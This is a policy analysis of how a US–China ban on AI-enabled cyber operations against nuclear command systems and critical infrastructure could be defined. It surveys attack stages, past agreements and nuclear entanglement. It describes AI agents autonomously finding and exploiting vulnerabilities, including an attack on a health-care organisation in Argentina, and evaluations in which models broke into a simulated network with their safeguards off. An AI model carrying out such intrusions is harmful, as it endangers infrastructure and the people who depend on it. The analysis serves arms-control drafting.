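# Defining prohibited AI-enabled cyber operations against nuclear command and critical infrastructure

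## Cyber operations, nuclear command and critical infrastructure: the basic terms

A rule against AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command systems and critical infrastructure must specify five things: which actors it binds, what acts it prohibits, which systems it protects, how much AI involvement brings an operation under the rule, and what exceptions apply. The United States and China have agreed in general terms that humans must stay in control of nuclear and major military decisions, but no text between the two governments specifies all five.

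The terms of a prohibition depend on one another. Suppose a draft says that no state may disrupt another state's power grid with an AI system that acts on its own. A government could comply and still spend years hiding access inside the grid's control computers, because hidden access alone does not disrupt the grid. It could also have an officer approve each step, so that the AI no longer acts on its own, or hand the work to a contractor and claim that the state did not act. Closing these gaps requires some knowledge of how such operations work and of the systems they affect.

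### The stages of a cyber operation

A cyber operation is any action taken through computer networks to enter, observe, alter or disrupt someone else's systems. It usually takes several steps, and a hypothetical attack on a power company shows their order.

The intruders begin with reconnaissance, finding out who works at the company, which of its computers face the internet and whose equipment it buys. They then gain entry to a first machine, such as a laptop in the billing department, with a stolen password or through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware. An exploit is the method or code that uses the flaw. The laptop holds little they want, so they move through the network, machine by machine, towards the computers of the engineers who run the grid. Then they establish persistence, a hidden way back in that survives a restart or a change of password. The final stage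 is the effect, in which they may copy the grid's maps and maintenance records or open circuit breakers and black out a city.

Until that last step, the spy and the saboteur do the same things. Both would want the copied maps, so a defender can infer little from the copying. A defender who discovers the intruders at the fourth stage sees hidden access to a control network and has to guess what it is for. The government behind the intrusion may not yet have decided, since it can order the access now and choose years later whether to use it. Specialists use the term "pre-positioning" for gaining and keeping hidden access in order to disrupt a system later. The term depends on the intruders' intention, which may leave no trace on the company's computers.

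*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) uses a finer division, a seven-step model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The model's final step is just as ambiguous, because in it the attacker may steal data, disrupt operations or push deeper into the network. The model has no separate step for movement inside a network, and Dubber and Lazar put some of that movement under "exploitation" and some under the final step. A clause that banned "exploitation" without defining it would therefore mean different things to readers who had learned different models.

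AI can help at any of these points. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Together, the users had applied AI to all 14 categories of attacker behaviour in a standard industry catalogue, from reconnaissance to impact. Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the study shows the range of uses but is weak evidence of how common each one is.

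### Operational technology and critical infrastructure

The power company's office systems hold e-mail, bills and personnel files. Operational technology consists of the computers that control physical equipment, such as breakers and transformers at a power company or pumps and valves at a waterworks. An intruder in the office systems can steal or destroy information, but one who reaches the operational technology can cut off power or damage a machine that takes months to replace.

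In practice, office systems and operational technology are hard to keep apart. Companies connect them so that managers can see how much power is flowing, but intruders can use the same connections to move between them. A company that loses only its office systems may also stop the physical service because it no longer trusts its own information. A ban that covered only operational technology would miss attacks on office systems that lead to a blackout in this way.

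Critical infrastructure, the wider category, covers systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, health care and finance. Each state draws up its own list.

### Nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. In a simplified case, a satellite or radar detects what looks like a missile launch. Officers at a warning centre judge whether the signal is real and brief the national leader. The leader decides, and any order goes to the crews of submarines, bombers or missile silos. NC3 must also prevent any weapon from being fired without an order from someone entitled to give it.

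*Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) summarizes a workshop of fifty specialists held at Stanford University in January 2019. It describes NC3 as a whole that runs from commander to weapons operator and includes trained personnel as well as hardware. The report found no common standards of performance. The United States was running a large amount of decades-old equipment, while China was adding modern technology to a much simpler base. The number of systems is also uncertain, since the report says in one place that nine states have nuclear weapons and fourteen have NC3 systems, but elsewhere counts at least fifteen systems. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that most researchers in the field are outsiders working around heavy secrecy. A drafter who writes "nuclear command systems" is therefore referring to systems that differ from country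 to country and that few people can describe in detail.

An intrusion into NC3 is dangerous even if it damages nothing. Officers who find an intruder in a warning network, like a power company that finds one in its own, must work out whether the intruder is gathering information or preparing to disable the network, and in a crisis they may have only minutes to decide. Some NC3 satellites and networks also serve conventional forces, an overlap specialists call entanglement, so the intruder may not have been looking for nuclear systems.

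### AI agents

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes an AI agent as an AI system that can plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks. The New Zealand government's definition, in NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, adds that such a model acts independently. In this sense, a system that looks for a vulnerability, tries an exploit, reads the error message and tries again is an agent, but a chatbot that explains the vulnerability to a hacker is not.

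An agent consists of a model and the software around it, called a harness. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the harness manages the model's memory and resources and determines when a human operator needs to step in. The same model can work under close supervision in one harness and almost alone in another, so a rule about human approval applies to the harness and the people using it.

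Johnson also recounts an attack on a health-care organisation in Argentina, as described by Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without saying how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found a vulnerability and exploited it. Any operation in which an AI system does part of the work, however small, is AI-enabled. The Argentine case was also an autonomous operation, because the AI chose and carried out consequential steps without a human approving each one. A person still picked the victim, which seems to be the usual pattern. In the attacks behind the FBI's recent warning, people chose the targets and supervised the runs, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026). A ban limited to operations with no human involvement would not have covered these cases.

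A ban needs to define even the term "AI". US agencies now write "super intelligence" instead, under an executive order mentioned in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). Elsewhere, that phrase usually means a machine far more capable than any human, so a Chinese or European reader could think a ban on "super intelligence" attacks covers nothing that exists.

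### Why a commitment would cover uses

Many arms control agreements limit how many missiles or warheads a state may have. AI models that can attack computer networks are hard to limit this way, because some of the capable ones are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once a developer has released the weights, users can remove the safeguards and share copies, which the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw. Anthropic could ban 832 accounts because it controls access to Claude, but nobody can ban people from using a model they have already downloaded.

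The best open model AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on short cyber tasks and one released up to seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and roughly $85 with the closed model it matched.

Attack software spreads in the same way. ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing a network's defences with AI, appeared in July 2026, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. It was taken down from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup reports 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers, but it does show that the takedown did little to stop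 the tool from spreading.

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a statement published on 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining tools like ARTEX with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attacks were also noisy and so fairly easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that stealthier tools could change this.

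The second warning, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), came out on 5 December. It describes campaigns since at least October in which attackers used AI in multiple phases, from reconnaissance to data theft, against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide. The FBI counts government and law enforcement among those sectors, which shows how broad a national list of critical infrastructure can be. Skinner notes that the bureau did not identify the attackers or say which US agencies they had targeted. The warning is good evidence that such campaigns are under way, but it gives little indication of how many there are or which governments, if any, are behind them.

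If AI agents exploit the same weaknesses as human hackers, as the NCSC's finding on novelty suggests, a treaty has no distinct "AI attack" to name and must base the ban on the act and the system. Critics may then ask why a ban should single out AI if the operation is the same one done faster. Speed is a large part of the answer, because an operation that gets in within 90 minutes leaves two governments very little time to ask each other what is happening.

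"Not novel" describes only the attacks the NCSC had seen, and the best models can do more. A week later AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which tested the two OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke through in every run they completed, without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off. The median cost of a success with the newer model was $168, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The test had no active defenders and simulated an office network, so it provides little evidence about operational technology. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC nonetheless expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027. A limit on possession agreed now would have to be enforced against files that are already on private computers or soon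 will be.

The remaining option is a use-based commitment, which is a promise not to use a technology in certain ways rather than a limit on having or building it. Its weakness is that it leaves the capability in place and binds only those who make the promise. Martin notes that the FBI has linked ARTEX to criminals as well as state-sponsored groups, and criminals will not sign such a commitment.

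### Two promises about AI and nuclear weapons

Public discussion often conflates two promises a nuclear-armed state could make. One is to keep AI out of its own nuclear decisions, so that a human always decides whether to launch. The other is not to use AI to attack another state's NC3.

A state can keep a promise of human control over nuclear launch while breaking a promise not to intrude into another state's nuclear command systems, and vice versa. State A may have a human at every point of its launch procedure while its AI agents infiltrate State B's early-warning network. State B may let software sort its radar data and recommend a response, yet never touch A's computers. The US and Chinese leaders' understandings of 2024 and 2026 are about human control. Dubber and Lazar likewise read the public statements of nuclear-armed states as showing a shared preference for keeping AI outside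 launch authority. Neither the understandings nor the statements specify what A's agents may do inside B's network.

Even so, the first promise is worth less without the second. Suppose A's agent feeds false information into B's warning system. B's president still decides in person, as B promised, but bases the decision on that false information.

Some dangerous uses of AI fall outside both promises. Dubber and Lazar describe a "cyber dead hand", an automated system that would launch a retaliatory cyberattack without human input if an attack killed a country's leaders or cut the country off. They expect military AI agents to target electricity, fuel and water. Such a system would use no nuclear weapons, so a promise of human control over launches would not apply, and a promise to leave NC3 alone would not protect a power grid. Only a rule that also covered critical infrastructure would apply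 to it.

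## What the United States and China have already agreed

Since 2015, the two governments have accepted several statements that come close to a rule on AI-enabled cyber operations, and have declined to support another. The statements address either hacking or AI, and none sets limits on both. The comparison below covers the five things a ban must specify.

| Text | Actors | Forbidden act | Protected systems | AI involvement | Exceptions |
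|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China cyber agreement, September 2015 | Both governments and those they "knowingly support" | Stealing business secrets for commercial advantage | Blank | Blank | Spying for any other purpose, by implication |
| UN infrastructure norm, 2015 and 2021 | All states, voluntarily | Intentional damage or impairment that already breaks international law | Critical infrastructure that serves the public | Blank | Whatever international law allows |
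| Lima statement, November 2024 | Both governments | Giving up human control of a nuclear decision | Blank | Human control, undefined | Blank |
| UN resolution on AI in NC3, 2025 | Nuclear-armed states, voluntarily | Letting AI start a decision on nuclear use | Blank (concerns a state's own NC3) | Human control and oversight | Blank |
| Washington summit texts, September 2026 | Both governments | Blank | Blank | "AI" or "super intelligence" incidents | Blank |
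| Shenzhen rule, as the US Treasury secretary described it, November 2026 | Both governments | Autonomous "major military actions" | Blank | A human "involved" | Actions that are not "major" |

### The cyber agreement of September 2015

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property over computer networks "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Because the promise covers only theft with that intent, a Chinese unit that copies a turbine's designs for a Chinese manufacturer breaks it, but one that copies them to learn how to wreck the turbine does not. The US government wanted this limit because its own agencies spy on foreign companies for security reasons, and it objected only to passing the results to business competitors.

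Six days before the announcement, David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* that the two sides were negotiating a broader commitment not to be the first to cripple the other's critical infrastructure with cyber weapons in peacetime. The published results did not include it. The two governments only welcomed a UN expert report from that summer, which included a weaker version of the idea.

The best-known evidence on compliance comes from *Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the American security company FireEye, which tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. FireEye counted about 60 networks that these groups were breaking into in February 2013, but by May 2016 the monthly figure was below 10. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, so the agreement cannot account for all of it. FireEye attributed it to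 several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking and US legal action. The company could also count only the intrusions it detected, so groups that became stealthier would have dropped out of the figures. Thirteen groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement.

American officials later concluded that China had stopped complying. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency (NSA) said that Chinese conduct had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. A month later the US Justice Department charged two men with acting in association with China's Ministry of State Security to steal data from more than 45 technology companies. China denied the charge. The dispute was hard to settle because the agreement's limits depended on the purpose of the theft. An investigator may be able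 to trace stolen files to a server in China, but also has to show that someone meant to give them to a company.

The purpose test also left out the intrusions that matter most for a ban on attacking infrastructure. In February 2024, US agencies and their allies accused a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, of pre-positioning itself in American communications, energy, transport and water networks. The agencies said it had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Beijing publicly called the story an American invention, although the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting and linked them to US support for Taiwan. Even if the American account is entirely right, Volt Typhoon did not breach the 2015 agreement, because hidden access to infrastructure such as water networks provides no commercial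 advantage.

### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

The expert report that Obama and Xi welcomed contains 11 voluntary norms. Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had agreed on them in July 2015. Under one of them, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its use in providing services to the public.

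This norm is the closest thing to the missing ban that both governments have accepted, since it specifies actors, acts and systems, but it has gaps. It forbids only acts that already violate international law, and states disagree about how that law applies to cyber operations. The word "intentionally" excludes an intruder who meant only to look around but caused a blackout by mistake. Pre-positioning neither damages nor impairs anything until someone uses the access, so a government could do what the United States accuses Volt Typhoon of doing and still claim to respect the norm. Nuclear command systems are not covered because they do not provide services to the public. A satellite that carries both civilian telephone calls and military orders might be covered, but only because of the civilian calls.

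A second UN expert group, with 25 members, elaborated the norm in 2021. It gave examples of critical sectors, including energy, water, health care, finance, transport, telecommunications and elections, and confirmed that each state decides what is critical. That helps a government that wants to protect a particular hospital network, but another government cannot know what it has promised to leave alone unless it has seen the first government's list.

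After 2021 the discussion continued in a working group open to all UN members, which closed in July 2025. Its final report, adopted by consensus, reaffirmed the existing norms and moved the discussion to a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. The states mentioned AI among the technologies that could change the threat but added no norm about it. The infrastructure norm still stands, but it is voluntary and no court or inspector enforces it.

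### Human control of nuclear weapons

At a summit in California in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. In a statement in Lima on 16 November 2024, the two leaders affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for care in the military use of AI generally. The statement concerns how each state handles its own weapons. It does not define "control", so a leader who approves in 30 seconds whatever a machine recommends could claim to exercise it.

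A 2025 UN General Assembly resolution went further, calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that contain AI, and for nuclear-armed states to affirm in their policies that such systems would not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, and China abstained.

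The vote suggests that these governments prefer to promise human control over nuclear decisions in their own words. It is poor evidence that any of them wants a machine to launch its missiles, and the United States, Britain and France had pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of every action critical to a nuclear decision. A drafter who wants these governments to sign should expect them to be just as reluctant to accept any text about NC3 that other states have written.

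### From Beijing to Washington

Donald Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that appears in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) and, with small variations, in most later documents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were also discussing guardrails for the most powerful AI models, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He doubted the talks would be happening if China were ahead. He said the plan was to put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then take them to the rest of the world. China is unlikely to sign anything on that basis. Specialists examined the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels for dialogue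 in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

The United States and China held the first session of a new AI dialogue in September, as part of their eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade talks are an odd setting for negotiating a future rule on cyber operations, because trade officials do not command either country's hackers and may know little about what they do.

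Xi's state visit to Washington followed, from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own account of the results, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduced both passages on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) says the countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and agreed to set up a channel for "SI incidents". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" instead. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the term does not appear in the Chinese passage.

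The difference does little harm as long as Washington applies its term to all AI, but a later administration could argue that the channel never covered ordinary hacking agents.

"Incident" is the vaguer word, and neither government defined it. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) paraphrases a speech on 10 November in which Bessent described a channel for either nation to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving "its models". If "its" means the sender's own models, the channel is for warning the other side that one of them has gone wrong. A government that found an unknown agent inside its power grid would instead want to ask the other side about it, and the published wording does not entitle it to an answer.

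The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could matter more to a cyber rule than the AI dialogue, since it would connect the people who run military operations. But the one-page Chinese statement gave few details, and the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

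It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met again as planned. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. On 10 November Bessent still described the dialogue as one the countries were "currently establishing", according to *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026). He said that the Shenzhen summit would advance it and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The official Chinese account of Shenzhen does not mention a separate session. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange, or the meeting may have been delayed.

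### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed about AI in Shenzhen differ by speaker. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition". The article converts dollar amounts into yen, so his words may have been translated into Japanese and back, and the quotations may not be exact.

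Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use the technology and that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes both remarks. The first could require human involvement throughout an action, while the second could require it only at the start.

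China's official account of the meeting contains no rule on military decisions. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, includes a remark by Xi that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The report lists this among Xi's own remarks, not among the points both sides agreed, which was to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It also uses different terms for the two leaders, with Trump proposing cooperation on *chaoji zhineng*, literally "super intelligence", and Xi speaking of *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for AI.

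Xi may have agreed to the rule despite the omission, since such readouts are selective and he had accepted the nuclear version in Lima. But a television interview with the US Treasury secretary provides very little legal basis for holding China to it. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the summit, neither side had explained how the rule would work.

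Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that day. The three announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their joint statement set out no steps for managing those risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Still, a promise not to interfere with nuclear command systems would fit more naturally in that dialogue than in talks about tariffs, and there has been no other obvious forum for it. The last US–Chinese meeting on nuclear arms control was in November 2023, and China then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

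The two leaders' next chance to clarify any of this is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. As of 5 December, the issues publicly left for that meeting were the tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce.

### Is a cyber operation a "major military action"?

Neither government has answered publicly. If "major" refers to effects, an AI agent that blacks out a city or blinds a missile-warning satellite has taken a major action, just as a bomber would have. This seems the most natural reading, and it would bring the worst cyberattacks under the Shenzhen rule. But it covers only the last stage of an operation, not pre-positioning.

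"Major" might instead refer to the size of the force or the rank of the officer who must approve the action. On that reading, a few people with rented servers would hardly qualify, even if they could cut power to a million homes.

The word "military" is also a problem because intelligence services carry out many of the operations in question. The Ministry of State Security, which the US Justice Department linked to the 2018 thefts, is a civilian body. A 2018 US law classes secret military operations in cyberspace as a "traditional military activity", so US lawyers could not easily deny that an attack by the armed forces' Cyber Command is military. They could deny it if the CIA carried out the same attack. A rule that covered only military operations would therefore give each state a reason to move its operations to a civilian agency.

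Even if all these doubts were resolved in favour of coverage, Bessent's rule would forbid only attacks without a human "involved". An officer might satisfy it by choosing the target and starting the agent, though how much human involvement should count is a separate drafting problem. Because the rule limits how a state decides to attack but not which targets it chooses, it would also permit even the most destructive attack on a power grid or a nuclear command network, provided that a person had ordered it.

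### Reservations on both sides

Trump has consistently resisted new rules on AI. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi's remarks at the White House did not fully support this claim. He said the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump again said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, BigGo Finance reported.

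His stated objection is that rules would make the United States lose its lead. That is a reason to reject limits on building or training models, but a much weaker reason to reject a promise not to attack certain systems, because such a promise would not slow American laboratories. The American agencies that carry out cyber operations would have more to lose from it, and they rarely argue in public.

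American officials also doubt that China would keep its word. They can point to the 2015 agreement and Volt Typhoon, and this year they have accused China of resuming nuclear tests. Bessent told CNBC that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. But anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and attack with it, so such an attack is weak evidence of what the Chinese government has done.

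Beijing's complaints start with US limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened those limits, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders left the dispute unresolved. An American proposal to restrain military AI can therefore look to China like another way to hold it back. A ban that treated both states' operations alike would be easier to defend against that suspicion than one that singled out the more capable models, most of which are American.

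China also objects to rules written by small groups of states. Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) reports that on 16 November, when a reporter asked about an AI declaration the United States had signed with nine other countries, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles in this field. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that in September Guo Jiakun, also of the foreign ministry, said China was willing to use the bilateral dialogue but wanted the UN to remain the main channel. Drafters therefore have a reason to build on the UN infrastructure norm, whose wording China has already accepted.

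China also accuses the United States of hiding inside systems that Chinese society depends on, the same kind of intrusion that Washington attributes to Volt Typhoon. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center, which supplies the standard time used by Chinese power, finance and communications networks, and had tried to reach its high-precision timing system. The United States has not confirmed this. Either government could reply that it has never signed anything forbidding such intrusions.

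## Defining the protected nuclear command systems

A promise to leave nuclear command systems alone has to specify which systems it covers, and governments can do this in at least four ways. They can list systems by name, describe the functions that a protected system performs, protect only equipment that serves nuclear forces exclusively, or protect everything nuclear forces rely on.

Three examples show how much the choice of definition matters. US Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) satellites detect the heat of a missile launch. Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites carry messages for both nuclear and conventional forces. The third example is a commercial telecom link, such as a line that a military rents from a telephone company. The table shows whether each definition would cover each system.

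| Definition | Early-warning satellite | Shared military network | Commercial telecom link |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of named systems | Yes, if listed | Yes, if listed | Only if the government reveals that nuclear forces use it |
| Description by function | Yes, because it warns of attack | Yes, because it carries nuclear orders | Yes, while it carries nuclear orders |
| Solely nuclear systems | No, if it also helps conventional forces | No | No |
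| Everything nuclear forces rely on | Yes | Yes | Yes, along with power supplies and much else |

### Testing the four definitions

A list of protected systems is the easiest definition to apply, because an officer planning an operation can check whether the target is on it. The US government has already published many candidates. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) names several warning radars, the SBIRS and AEHF satellites and two types of command aircraft. But it also cites an estimate of 204 separate systems, and *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts more than 250 components, so a short list would omit most of the architecture. The list would also need updating, because the Space Force is developing successors to both groups of satellites.

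A definition by function would automatically cover the successors. The Pentagon's description, which Cortino and Murphy reproduce, has five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces and managing them. These are too broad for a ban because managing the forces includes training, so an intrusion into the computer that schedules a missile crew's courses would count as an attack on nuclear command. A drafter could limit the definition to warning of an attack, supporting the leader's decision and carrying orders to the weapons. Both groups of satellites would fall under this narrower definition.

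The telecom link is harder to classify. According to Larsen's history of the American system, the plan in the 1950s was to send orders to bomber bases over commercial telephone networks and long-range radios. Land lines are still part of the architecture, and the Pentagon has looked for ways to use commercial systems in future improvements. Under a functional definition, the ban would cover a rented line whenever it carried nuclear orders, but an attacker might be unable to tell when it did.

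Armed forces would probably find a ban on attacking solely nuclear systems the easiest to accept, because it would protect very little and let them attack nearly everything an enemy uses in a conventional war. The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War* quotes the nuclear policy scholar James Acton as writing that American early-warning satellites served a purely nuclear purpose until the mid-1980s. They now also help missile defences to find conventional missiles, so the ban would not cover them. It might protect even less in China, which may control its conventional and nuclear missiles through a single command system, according to *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021).

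In theory, such a ban would reward a state for separating its nuclear systems from its conventional ones. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives reasons to doubt that China would respond to this incentive. Mixing nuclear and conventional forces may help China deter American attacks on its conventional forces, and separating them would be hard for the organisation that runs its land-based missiles. Separation would also be expensive for Russia.

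Perkovich and colleagues give the broadest definition, which covers "the entire apparatus of information and telecommunications" behind nuclear operations and decisions, including auxiliary systems such as power supplies. This makes sense in a study of risks, because a warning centre cannot work without electricity. But to comply with a ban this broad, an attacker would have to know which substations feed which bases. A government could also put its whole conventional command network off limits by sending a little nuclear traffic through it.

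### How entanglement could lead to escalation

Military planners once treated early-warning and nuclear communications systems as off limits in a conventional war, according to *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study of warning technology. That restraint is harder to sustain now that the same systems are also used to fight conventional wars.

Acton set out the danger in an article and a shorter summary, both from 2018. The summary, *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (Acton, 2018), uses "entanglement" more broadly than most writers do. A command system is entangled if it is dual-use, meaning that it serves both nuclear and conventional operations, or if non-nuclear weapons can threaten it. Acton sees four trends increasing entanglement in the United States, China and Russia:

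- Non-nuclear weapons, including cyber weapons, have improved.
- Command systems have become digital and, at least in the United States, have fewer backups.
- The United States relies more on dual-use equipment, and China and Russia almost certainly use some.
- All three countries' plans for conventional war appear to put more emphasis on attacking the enemy's command systems.

In one of Acton's examples, Russia is fighting a conventional war in Europe, and American defences keep shooting down its non-nuclear ballistic missiles. Russia then attacks the US early-warning system to weaken those defences. Acton calls this an "incidental attack" because its purpose is conventional but it also damages a nuclear system. The United States uses the same system to defend its territory against a limited nuclear strike, so it may conclude that Russia is preparing one. Acton calls this mistake "misinterpreted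 warning".

American leaders might also escalate even if they did not expect an immediate nuclear strike. US strategy aims to limit the damage from a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles before launch and intercepting others in flight. Both tasks require good sensors and communications. If China began degrading them during a conventional war, Washington could fear that it would soon lose its chance to limit the damage, and act first. Acton calls this the "damage-limitation window". In a preface added to *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018), he explains that he does not think damage-limitation operations would work against China or Russia. But leaders might not want to lose the option, partly because they might not understand how unlikely it was to succeed.

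China or Russia could interpret a US strike on one of its dual-use radars as the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces. It might then threaten nuclear use, or move its mobile missiles out of their bases to protect them, and Washington could mistake this movement for preparation to fire. According to *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019), China appeared to be considering a policy of launching its missiles while an attack was still on its way. Under such a policy, losing a warning radar would put much more pressure on Chinese leaders to fire.

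No war has tested these scenarios. Acton reasons from published doctrine and from what particular systems do, and he expects threats or further conventional strikes to be more likely responses than nuclear use. Acton and colleagues also report that Chinese and Russian experts generally do not regard unintended escalation as a serious risk. Even so, the scenarios are plausible enough to count against a definition limited to solely nuclear systems, because it would leave out the systems where a rival's reason for attacking could be misread.

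### Three routes to unintended escalation in cyberspace

Acton's 2018 scenarios mostly involve physical attacks. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes three ways a cyber operation could make a state wrongly believe that a rival was attacking its nuclear forces.

Spying on a nuclear command network can be mistaken for an attack. Every nuclear-armed state wants to know whether its rivals are preparing to launch, and it might find out by hiding software in a rival's command network. If the rival's engineers find the software, they may eventually establish that it can only copy data, but more harmful software could still get in through the same vulnerability. The copying is alarming too, because an attacker could use the locations of mobile missiles to destroy them. Whether a ban should cover spying alone is a question about which acts to prohibit, not which systems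 to protect.

Malware aimed at a purely conventional network can accidentally spread to a nuclear one. Planners find this risk harder to estimate than the risk of a bomb missing its target and hitting a nearby building, because they usually cannot test the malware on the real network and may not know everything that connects to it. Disconnecting the nuclear network reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain also has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and the two command systems may connect there. An AI agent that picks its own path through a network adds to the danger because its operators may not know where it has gone.

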